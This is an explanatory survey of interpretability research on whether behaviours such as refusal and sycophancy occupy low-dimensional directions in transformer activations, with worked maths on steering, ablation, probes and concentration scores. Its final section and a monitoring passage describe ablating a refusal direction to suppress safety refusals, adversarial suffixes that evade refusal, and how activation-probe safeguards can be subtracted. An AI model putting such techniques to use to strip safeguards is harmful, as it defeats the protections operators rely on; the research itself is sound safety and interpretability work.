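# Whether behavioural directions in transformer activations concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces, and how to test it with null controls

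## Behavioural directions and what it means for them to be concentrated

A behavioural direction is a direction in a language model's internal vector space that tracks or changes something the model does, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy). Researchers usually find one by comparing the model's activations (its internal numbers) on text that shows the behaviour with its activations on matching text that doesn't. Many then claim that the behaviour is concentrated in one direction, or a handful, in a space with several thousand dimensions. This claim has at least four different meanings, and it can be true of a model in one sense but false in another.

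### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of $d$ numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the effect of block $i$ as

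$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i)),$$

where $h_i$ is the token's vector before the block, norm rescales that vector to a standard length, and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. The block adds to the vector and never replaces it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. *Undercurrent* (2026), a description of software for monitoring live models, calls it the standard place to take measurements.

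The dimension $d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a toy model with $d = 4$, if the stream holds (5, −4, 0, 0) and an attention block outputs (0, 0, 1, −1), the stream then holds their sum, (5, −4, 1, −1).

### Reading a behaviour from activations

Take pairs of texts that match except that one shows the behaviour, $s_i^+$, and the other does not, $s_i^-$. The paired contrast is

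$$\Delta_i = h(s_i^+) - h(s_i^-).$$

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) takes both activations at the last token. If the toy model's activation is (5, −4, 1, −1) for a text in which it corrects a user's mistake and (7, −2, 3, 1) for the sycophantic partner, the contrast is the second minus the first, (2, 2, 2, 2). If a second pair gives (−3, 8, 2, 3) with the behaviour and (−7, 4, −2, −1) without it, the contrast is (4, 4, 4, 4).

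The difference of means is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it, $m = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-$. In the toy model, $m$ is (3, 3, 3, 3), which is also the average of the two contrasts. Dividing $m$ by its length, 6, gives the unit vector $v$ = (½, ½, ½, ½), the toy model's behavioural direction. The difference of means doesn't require paired prompts. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) defines it for any two contrasting sets of prompts.

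A linear probe is a classifier with one weight per coordinate. It outputs

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples. With $w = v$ and $b = -2.5$, the first sycophantic activation scores 2, a probability of 0.88, and its partner scores −2, a probability of 0.12.

Training will not generally return $w = v$, though. As Pham and colleagues note, the difference of means coincides with the best linear discriminant (Fisher's) when the scatter within each class is equally large in every direction. Otherwise the discriminant gives less weight to noisy directions: $w \propto S^{-1} m$, where $S$ is the within-class scatter and $m$ is the difference of means. If $m = (3, 3, 3, 3)$ and the noise variance is 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the other three, then $w$ is proportional to $(0.01,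 1, 1, 1)$. The probe gives the first coordinate a hundredth of the weight it gives each of the others, although the difference of means weights all four equally.

### Changing a behaviour through activations

We can represent $k$ directions together as the rows of a matrix $V$, with the rows at right angles to each other and each of length 1. The part of an activation $h$ that lies in the subspace they span is its projection, $Ph = V^\top V h$. For the single direction $v$, this is $(v \cdot h)\,v$. The activation (7, −2, 3, 1) has $v \cdot h = 4.5$, so its projection is (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25).

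Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$. Adding $4v$ to (5, −4, 1, −1) gives (7, −2, 3, 1), exactly its sycophantic partner. The match is never this exact in real models, and the right $\alpha$ depends on the layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites measurements in which the length of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, so an added vector that is relatively large in an early layer may be negligible in a later one.

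Ablation subtracts the projection, $h' = h - Ph$. It changes (7, −2, 3, 1) to (4.75, −4.25, 0.75, −1.25), which has no component along $v$. Wang and colleagues treat steering as a test of whether the directions are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation as evidence on whether they are necessary for it.

All of this assumes that behaviours have directions. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, formalised that assumption using counterfactual pairs and connected it to both probing and intervention. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, that some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong version, that nearly all are, and considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version is enough reason to ask whether behavioural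 directions are concentrated.

### Four claims that share a name

When someone calls a behavioural signal concentrated, the claim may be any of these:

1. Few coordinates: most of the signal sits in a few of the $d$ numbers, as the model stores them.
2. Few contrast directions: the paired contrasts nearly all lie in a subspace with small $k$, however that subspace is tilted relative to the coordinates.
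3. High variance: the behavioural direction lies among the directions along which ordinary activations vary most.
4. Few control directions: steering and ablating a few directions is enough to switch the behaviour on and off.

The toy model shows that one of these claims can hold while others fail. Its two contrasts lie on one line, so the claim about contrast directions holds perfectly. The claim about coordinates fails as badly as it can, because the squared length is split equally among the four coordinates. Suppose that ordinary text moves the activation mostly along (1, −1, 0, 0). That direction is orthogonal to $v$, so the claim about variance fails too. Whether the claim about control holds depends on the rest of the network. If later blocks use the component along $v$ at this token to produce the behaviour, adding $4v$ produces sycophancy. If they pick up the behaviour from an earlier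 token through attention, adding $4v$ here does nothing. The contrasts are the same in both cases.

Contrasts can also span several directions when only one controls the behaviour. Suppose three pairs give contrasts of (4, 3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 3), where the 4 comes from the behaviour and the 3s come from accidental differences in topic or length. These contrasts span three directions, but if later blocks use only the first coordinate, one direction controls the behaviour completely.

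Only one implication among the four always holds. Contrasts that stay inside two coordinates span at most two directions, so few coordinates implies few contrast directions. The reverse fails, as a rotation shows. Turning the axes until $v$ becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) puts the signal in one coordinate without changing the contrasts, the variances or the control.

In real models the claims are at least correlated. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality, and found that steering worked more reliably when the paired contrasts agreed more closely in direction. Braun also built steering vectors from seven styles of prompt. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well, so even when one direction can control a behaviour, other directions may also be able to control it.

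The number of directions needed to control a behaviour can also depend on how the behaviour is defined. For refusal, the most studied example, Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two small open models, but that five did not reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as when the model is told to refuse everything. Some of that failure may be due to damage to the model, because ablating three or five directions began to make one model's replies incoherent, and the score counts only coherent replies.

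The best evidence on variance gives some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that behaviours sit in high-variance directions. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, computed difference-of-means directions for 27 word-level concepts in 17 models and found that these directions leaned towards the low-variance end in every model. Random directions also lean that way, and the result held against matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models. They measured the variance of the unembedding (the table of output vectors, one per vocabulary token), not of activations, and a contrast between single words is very different from a behaviour like sycophancy.

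### Anisotropy and outlier coordinates

Activations fill their space very unevenly, whatever behaviour is being studied. This property, called anisotropy, complicates two of the four claims, the ones about coordinates and variance. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual symptom as vectors crowding into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have similar activations. Researchers have attributed it to the training objective, rare words, the attention mechanism and the regularities of syntax. They first treated it as a defect, but that view has softened, partly because a perfectly even spread is not always compatible with the clusters that make linear classification possible.

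Variance is spread very unevenly across directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components (the directions of greatest variance, in order) hold 40 to 90% of the variance in six models with $d$ around 5,000. That figure pools all layers and uses only prompts built from worked examples, which probably inflates it. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured each layer separately in a 12-layer model with $d = 768$. The effective dimension, a continuous count of the directions that share the variance, was roughly ten in the middle of the network and seventy or more at the end.

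This changes how much similarity to expect by chance. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, about 0.016. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice that, for the similarity between what neighbouring layers of Llama add on unrelated tokens. Each layer's additions clustered in some 500 to 800 directions, which made chance overlap larger. For the same reason, a contrast between any two sets of text will tend to look low-dimensional.

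A further problem is that some individual coordinates reach extreme values, although the architecture favours none of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that every block reads from and writes to the stream through a full matrix, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model in different coordinates. A feature with no preferred axis should put about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length on each of the $d$ coordinates. In a 200-million-parameter model, they found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They suspected that the cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, and the favoured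 coordinates did not appear.

The most extreme outliers, which Sun and colleagues call massive activations, occur in a few coordinates, on a few tokens, and only in the middle layers. One or two early blocks add them and late blocks cancel them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. A 1% change in a coordinate of 8,000 is 80. If a contrast has four coordinates and the other three differ by 5, it is (80, 5, 5, 5). Nearly 99% of its squared length is then in one coordinate, and a researcher could mistake that for a concentrated behaviour. Li and Subramani also found that in models whose variance collapses onto a few directions in the middle layers, steering a grammatical feature such as tense worked less well in those layers, although probes there stayed accurate.

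Outlier coordinates can matter a great deal to a model's performance, which makes it easier to mistake them for the location of a particular behaviour. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, set one coordinate at a time to zero throughout Qwen3-8B and tested the model on exam questions in 57 subjects. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject cut average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, while zeroing the hundredth most damaging cut it by 1.3 points. Picking the worst of several thousand coordinates on 50 questions per subject inflates the drop a little, but it can't explain 51 points. However, guessing would also score about 22% on four-option questions, so the model had stopped working, and the drop is little evidence of where any one ability or behaviour is located. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, trace outliers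 in the last layer to a standing bias towards predicting frequent words.

### Monitoring and steering

Google uses probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, and their best probes rivalled a language model used as a classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, so a small subspace isn't needed to save money. The number of directions matters more for coverage, because if a behaviour takes several directions, a probe that reads only one will miss some instances. Probes do miss things when inputs change, and Kramár and colleagues had the most trouble moving from short prompts to long ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports better accuracy from a small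 recurrent network than from the usual linear readout. Both papers also changed how the probe combines evidence across tokens, so neither result shows how many directions the signal needs.

Steering along a direction also changes everything else that depends on it. Ablating one low-variance direction may have almost no side effects, while ablating fifty, or a single high-variance one, may badly degrade the model's writing. A safeguard confined to a small subspace is also vulnerable, because if one direction carries it, anyone who can edit the activations can subtract that direction.

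Researchers hold three main views. Some think one direction or a few coordinates are enough to capture a behaviour, some think it takes several directions, and others think the signal is spread across many dimensions. They disagree on five questions. Is the concentration score higher than chance would give? Do random directions change behaviour as much as the behavioural directions do? Does a small subspace predict behaviour as well as a probe on the full activation? Does removing the subspace remove the behaviour? Are the directions that detect a behaviour the same ones that produce it?

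## How concentration is measured

The same hundred contrasts can score as one-dimensional or ninety-dimensional, depending on the formula and how much noise the contrasts contain. Chance alone can also give several common scores values that look like strong evidence of concentration. Each score is relevant to only one or two of the four claims.

### Share of squared length

The simplest score takes a behavioural direction $v$ of length 1 and measures how much of it lies in $k$ chosen directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others:

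$$f_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (u_j \cdot v)^2.$$

The shares over all $d$ directions of a basis add up to 1. Computing $f_k$ with coordinates as the $k$ directions tests the claim about coordinates, while computing it with the top $k$ principal components of ordinary activations tests the claim about variance.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, reports shares of the second kind for a direction computed as the average activation of Llama 3 8B Instruct when it disagreed with a user, minus the average when it agreed. The top 5 principal components held 28.4% of the direction's squared length, the top 10 held 31.4%, and the top 20 held 33.7%. The first 5 components therefore held far more than the next 15, which added only about 5 percentage points, but about two thirds of the squared length lay outside all 20.

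We can judge these figures by comparing them with the chance value. A random unit vector has on average $1/d$ of its squared length on each coordinate, so any $k$ directions fixed in advance account for an average of $k/d$ of its squared length. In 4,096 dimensions, 16 directions account for 0.39%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Twenty directions account for 0.49%, so Buchan's 33.7% is about 70 times the chance value.

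The $k/d$ baseline is too low, though, because it assumes that a meaningless direction is equally likely to point anywhere. A difference of means contains sampling error, which varies most in the same directions as the activations. If the top 20 components account for a third of the variance, then a direction consisting only of sampling error has roughly a third of its squared length in those components. This is the main reason to build a null distribution from real activations rather than use a formula.

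The formula also fails if the researcher picks the $k$ directions after looking at $v$. The coordinates of a random direction behave almost exactly like independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The largest 10% of such draws, ignoring sign, are those beyond $t = 1.645$ standard deviations, and their share of the total squared length is

$$2t\,\phi(t) + 0.10 \approx 0.34 + 0.10 = 0.44,$$

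where $\phi$ is the Gaussian density. So "10% of the coordinates carry 44% of the signal" is an exact description of a random vector. For the largest 16 coordinates out of 4,096 the chance share is 4.0%, ten times the figure for 16 coordinates fixed in advance.

A related score for the claim about variance measures the fraction of the activations' variance that lies along $v$. This is $v^\top C v / \mathrm{tr}(C)$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is their total variance. Its average over random directions is exactly $1/d$. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.1% in a Gemma model and 84.7% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the direction that best separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses. Even 0.1% is above average, since the average in a space with several thousand dimensions is well under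 0.1%. The 84.7% could come from a dominant behaviour or from an outlier coordinate that happens to differ between the two groups.

### Unevenness across coordinates

Some scores avoid choosing $k$. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, works on the squared coordinates $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_d$, sorted from smallest to largest:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2i - d - 1)\,a_i}{d \sum_i a_i}.$$

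The Gini coefficient of a direction's squared coordinates is 0 when all coordinates are equal in size, as in the toy direction (½, ½, ½, ½), and $(d-1)/d$ when only one of the $d$ coordinates is nonzero. The contrast (80, 5, 5, 5) scores 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four coordinates. A random direction in a large space scores about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, so a direction that scores 0.6 there is slightly more even than chance. Some researchers use absolute values instead of squares, which lowers the chance value to 0.41.

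Another option is $1/\sum_j v_j^4$, which counts how many coordinates share the squared length. For a random direction it is about $d/3$, or 1,365 when $d = 4{,}096$. All of these scores test only the claim about coordinates, and they change if we rotate the axes.

A single $k$ can also hide a long tail. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how strongly single feed-forward units in a small GPT-2-style model respond to each of 512 tokens, and counted in the same way how many tokens share the response. The median unit's count was 115. Its top 8 tokens held 18% of the response and its top 32 held 42%, so a list of the top 8, which is what people usually read, leaves out most of what drives the unit. Oskin's remedy is to report results over a range of cutoffs, which works just as well for directions.

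### Singular values and effective dimension

For the claim about contrast directions, the natural object is the matrix $D$ whose rows are the $n$ paired contrasts. Its singular value decomposition finds the direction that captures the most squared length across all the contrasts, then the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The squared singular value $\sigma_i^2$ is the squared length that direction $i$ captures, so the top $k$ directions hold a share

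$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

The three contrasts in the earlier example were (4, 3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 3), where the 4 represents the behaviour and the 3s represent incidental differences in topic. The squared singular values of the matrix with these contrasts as rows are 57, 9 and 9, so the top direction accounts for 76% of their sum.

The participation ratio condenses the whole list into one number. With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues (squared singular values, or variances along principal components),

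$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio (PR) is 100/42, or 2.38. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) explains that $D$ equal eigenvalues give a PR of exactly $D$, and that adding a tiny one hardly changes the PR but raises the ordinary rank by one. The paper also cites a finding that the top PR directions typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance. In the example, the top two explain 80%.

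The entropy-based effective rank has the same purpose. It converts the eigenvalues to proportions $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ and computes

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

which is 2.97 for the same four eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two scores often agree qualitatively but can come apart when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to small eigenvalues. The gap can be very large. If one direction holds half the variance and 500 others hold 0.1% each, the participation ratio is 4.0 and the effective rank is 45. Neither is wrong. A researcher who wants to know how many directions dominate should use the first, and one who worries about what a small subspace leaves out should use the second.

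*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) found that activations in language models have heavy-tailed spectra, with eigenvalues that fall off roughly as a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. It reports both $\alpha$ and the effective rank. In 4,096 dimensions, $\alpha = 1$ would give a participation ratio of 48 and $\alpha = 2$ would give 2.5, so a modest error in $\alpha$ can change the participation ratio a lot. The paper also found that effective rank falls, rises and falls again during pretraining while the loss only decreases, so effective rank isn't a fixed property of an architecture.

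Rotation doesn't change either score, so they can't test the claim about coordinates. Both depend on scale, so one outlier coordinate can dominate them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes this problem in a table of steering's effects on many behaviours, where the raw participation ratio mixes real structure with differences in the behaviours' scales. Standardising each behaviour removes the scale part. Removing the top component raised the raw value from about 2.3 to about 6.6. Likewise, removing the 6 from the eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1 raises the participation ratio from 2.38 to 2.67. A low value may therefore reflect one dominant direction plus a broad remainder rather than a small subspace that contains everything.

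Low effective dimension can also be a sign that a model trained poorly. Oskin trained the same architecture eight times, and three runs failed to converge properly. Participation ratios in the early layers were 98 to 107 for the five good runs and 30 to 46 for the three failed runs. All three failed runs also scored as easier to interpret than any of the good runs, because there was less variety to predict.

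*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) instead applies the Two-NN estimator to paired contrasts. For each contrast, it takes the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other contrast and $r_2$ to the second nearest. In a space of dimension $D$, the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-D}$, so the typical ratio gives an estimate of $D$. Two-NN measures local dimension, which can be lower than the number of linear directions the points span. A circle spans a plane and a curve can wind through fifty dimensions, but both have a Two-NN dimension of 1. Contrasts with a low Two-NN dimension may therefore still span many linear directions, which are what steering and ablation use. Chun and colleagues found that noise makes Two-NN substantially overestimate the dimension.

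### Centred and uncentred decompositions

Principal component analysis (PCA) normally begins by centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row. This is usually sensible for ordinary activations, but for paired contrasts it removes what the researcher is looking for, because the average contrast is the difference of means.

The three toy contrasts have an average of (4, 1, 1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2, −1, −1), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, −1, 2). The first coordinate, the only one that carries the behaviour, is now zero in all three. PCA on these vectors gives two equally strong directions and a participation ratio of 2, but these reflect only incidental differences in topic. Without centring, the top direction is proportional to (4, 1, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the behaviour's axis.

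In general, Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, use the identity

$$\bar D^\top \bar D = D^\top D - n\,\bar\Delta\,\bar\Delta^\top,$$

where $\bar D$ is the centred matrix and $\bar\Delta$ is the average contrast. Centring subtracts a single direction's worth of squared length, $n\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2$, and keeps everything else. Here that is 57 out of a total of 75.

Kim and You prove that the top uncentred direction approximately equals the mean direction when the mean is long compared with the spread. They call the claim that the two are always equal a folk theorem. By their bound, the cosine similarity is at least 0.9 if the mean's squared length is at least 5.3 times the gap between the largest and smallest variances. With a shorter mean, the top direction can be a blend of the behaviour and whatever else varies most. Centring does little harm if the variation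 runs parallel to the mean, as it does for the contrasts (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4, 4), which differ only in length.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared steering with the mean contrast to steering with the first principal component of the contrasts. They point out that if every contrast were identical, the ideal case for steering, the centred contrasts would all be zero and the first principal component would be undefined. They also prove that the mean contrast minimises the average squared distance between each shifted activation and its partner. Their experiments are better evidence because they measure behaviour rather than distance. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking. The mean contrast gave the target answer a higher probability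 than the first principal component did in every case, by 7 to 29 percentage points.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a method that centres the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its base model, takes the top $k$ eigenvectors, and builds a steering vector from projections onto them. The vector therefore keeps only the part of any shift common to all the differences that lies within the $k$ directions of greatest variation. The method then rescales the vector to the length of the average difference, but this can't restore the missing part.

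The safest course is probably to report the two pieces separately. The share of squared length that the common shift explains is

$$\frac{n\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2},$$

and its value for pure noise is $1/n$ on average, or 2% for fifty pairs. The participation ratio of the centred contrasts then describes only how the contrasts disagree with one another.

### Two opposite sampling biases

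Fifty contrasts span at most fifty directions, whatever the model is like. Chun and colleagues show that the ordinary participation ratio follows, approximately,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

where $P$ is the number of samples, $Q$ is the number of coordinates if the researcher sees only some of them, and $\gamma$ is the true value. With a language model all the coordinates are available, so the $Q$ term drops out. Pure noise in 4,096 dimensions has $\gamma = 4096$, but fifty contrasts of it give $1/(1/50 + 1/4096)$, about 49. A researcher who reports "49 effective dimensions out of 4,096" may have measured only the size of the dataset.

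The participation ratio comes out too low because its denominator, a sum of squared dot products over all pairs of samples, includes each sample paired with itself. For noise with variance 1 per coordinate, the squared dot product of two different samples averages $d$, but that of a sample with itself is about $d^2$. With fifty contrasts as the samples, self-pairs are only 2% of the terms, but each is about $d$ = 4,096 times larger than the others, so they dominate the sum. The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues averages only over terms in which all the samples are distinct.

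The corrected estimate was tested on last-token activations from a Llama 3 base model, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, although it rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences.

Noise has the opposite effect, because it makes a concentrated signal look spread out. Suppose the behaviour shifts activations by exactly 1 along one axis, and each contrast also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate. The noise looks small, but over 4,096 coordinates its length is $0.1 \times 64 = 6.4$, several times the signal. Averaging 100 contrasts cuts that length by a factor of 10, to 0.64. The cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is then

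$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d s^2/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.41}} \approx 0.84,$$

where $s$ is the noise per coordinate. About 29% of the estimate's squared length lies off the axis, scattered over the other 4,095 coordinates.

| Pairs | Participation ratio of pure noise | Cosine of estimated with true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 804 | 0.98 |
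| 10,000 | 2,906 | 0.998 |

Both biases can affect the same score, and they can't be relied on to cancel. In the example with a shift of 1, the noise-free contrasts are one-dimensional, so their participation ratio is 1. Noise raises the ratio of the uncentred contrasts to about 1,230, and having only 100 contrasts lowers it to 93, which is still 93 times the correct value.

Oskin notes that noise adds about the same amount to every eigenvalue, which pulls the participation ratio up towards $d$. To remove this effect, Oskin splits the contexts for each token into two halves and computes the covariance between them, to which independent noise contributes nothing on average. The correction changed the score by less than one unit in Oskin's models. Chun and colleagues use the same idea with two trials per input. For behavioural contrasts, the equivalent would be two rewordings of every pair.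 The choice of rewordings then determines what counts as noise. If both keep the topic, variation due to topic stays in the score.

A split also helps estimate how accurate a single direction is. Computing the difference of means separately on two halves of the pairs gives two directions, with cosine similarity $r$. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the direction from all the pairs has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the true one. In the example, $r$ would be 0.55, which recovers the cosine of 0.84.

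Braun found that steering vectors computed from 100 contrast pairs mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the similarity was mostly above 0.95. This agreement is evidence against random error, but not against bias in the dataset. If the answers on one side of the pairs are consistently longer, for example, all the vectors will reflect that difference.

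### Accuracy as a function of k

The remaining approach is to train a probe on $k$ directions or coordinates and plot its accuracy as $k$ grows. Unlike squared length, accuracy depends on the noise. In the earlier example, the difference of means was (3, 3, 3, 3), and the noise variance was 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the others. The first coordinate holds 25% of the squared length but contributes only 0.3% of the separation between the classes (9/100 out of 27.09).

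The trouble with accuracy is that it saturates. Suppose two equally common classes lie $\delta$ noise standard deviations apart, with equal Gaussian noise in every direction. A subspace holding a share $f$ of the squared length of the difference supports an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{f}\,\delta\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. With $\delta = 8$, the full activation gives 99.997% and a subspace with only a quarter of the signal still gives 97.7%. Now spread the same signal perfectly evenly over 768 coordinates. Any 35 of them, picked blindly, give 80%. High accuracy from a few coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the others hold little.

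The most systematic use of such curves is intrinsic probing, which tests where a representation encodes a property as well as whether it does. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, looked for the set of $k$ coordinates from which a probe best predicts a grammatical property such as tense or number. Trying every set is impossible, so they started with the single best coordinate and repeatedly added the one that helped most, up to 50. Even this greedy search would normally require training a new probe for every candidate at every step. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, calculated that this would take more than 37,000 probes for one property in a 768-dimensional model.

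The 2020 study used a Gaussian probe to avoid fitting a new probe for each subset of coordinates. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, it fitted the mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$ of the full vectors. It then classified each new word by which Gaussian made its vector most probable. The probe for any subset of coordinates uses only the matching entries of $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$. The study fitted the probe on training data, selected coordinates on validation data and scored them on a separate test set.

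The study applied this method to 36 languages and two kinds of word vector: the final layer of multilingual BERT, an early transformer, and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Its main score was mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the property, as a fraction of the maximum, because accuracy had proved misleading. In Latin, the probe was right a little over 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the mutual information was roughly zero.

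On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 coordinates were enough to reach the point of diminishing returns, compared with about 10 of fastText's 300. The two results are closer as proportions, at about 5% and 3%. With two coordinates, fastText reached 0.31 of the maximum information, around twice BERT's figure, but with 50 the gap was 0.05. Accuracy with 50 coordinates was about as good as with the full vector.

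These figures assume that coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution, which real ones often don't. The estimated information also sometimes fell as the probe received more coordinates, which is impossible for true information, so the researchers reported the best value that any smaller subset had reached. Stańczak and colleagues instead trained a probe, linear in most of their experiments, on randomly drawn subsets of coordinates so that it worked reasonably well on any of them. Across 29 combinations of language and property, it generally recovered more information than the Gaussian probe.

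Intrinsic probing tests only the claim about coordinates. With the evenly spread signal above, 35 coordinates give 80% accuracy, but the single direction that averages all 768 gives 99.997%. These studies also examine grammatical properties, and BERT's final layer is far from the middle layers where people usually steer chat models.

None of these scores tests the claim about control, because none involves changing the model's activations while it runs. The score that does is the share of a steering effect that remains after the steering direction is projected onto $k$ dimensions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) projected difference-of-means directions onto a subspace of at most 16 dimensions, chosen because the model's answers were most sensitive to changes within it. The projection kept 93 to 104% of the effect on the answers, and the discarded part had almost no effect,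 even though it held some of the squared length. Random directions inside the same subspace had much weaker effects, so the result depends on the direction as well as the subspace.

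## The view that one direction or a few coordinates suffice

Supporters of this view rely mostly on evidence that a single vector can control a behaviour. They argue that if adding the vector produces the behaviour and ablating it stops the behaviour, then the behaviour is one-dimensional for the purposes of steering, even if the vector has thousands of nonzero coordinates. A separate claim is that a small fraction of those coordinates produces most of the vector's effect.

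### Refusal in thirteen chat models

The best-known evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions. They then used separate validation instructions to choose one direction from up to several hundred candidates per model. Ablating the chosen direction had to suppress refusal while leaving the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and adding it had to induce refusal.

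They then tested the direction on new instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, ablating the direction cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier labelled safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. In each of the 13 models, a single direction could both suppress and induce refusal, although the strength of the effect varied.

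Most of Arditi and colleagues' controls check whether ablation damages the model. On general benchmarks the average drop was under 1%, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where all 13 models did worse. They also excluded directions from the final layers, since ablating one of those might only stop the model from writing the opening words of a refusal. The side effects are small partly because the selection rejected any direction that changed behaviour on harmless instructions. But they describe the work as an existence proof, and for that purpose it's fair to search hundreds of candidates and test the best one on new data.

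The main experiments don't include random directions as controls. This omission matters less for ablation than for addition, because ablating a random direction removes on average only $1/d$ of an activation's squared length and would probably have no effect.

There is also some evidence that the direction matters when nobody is editing activations. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that, added to the end of a harmful request, stops a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues tested only one such suffix, on one small Qwen model. It lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high.

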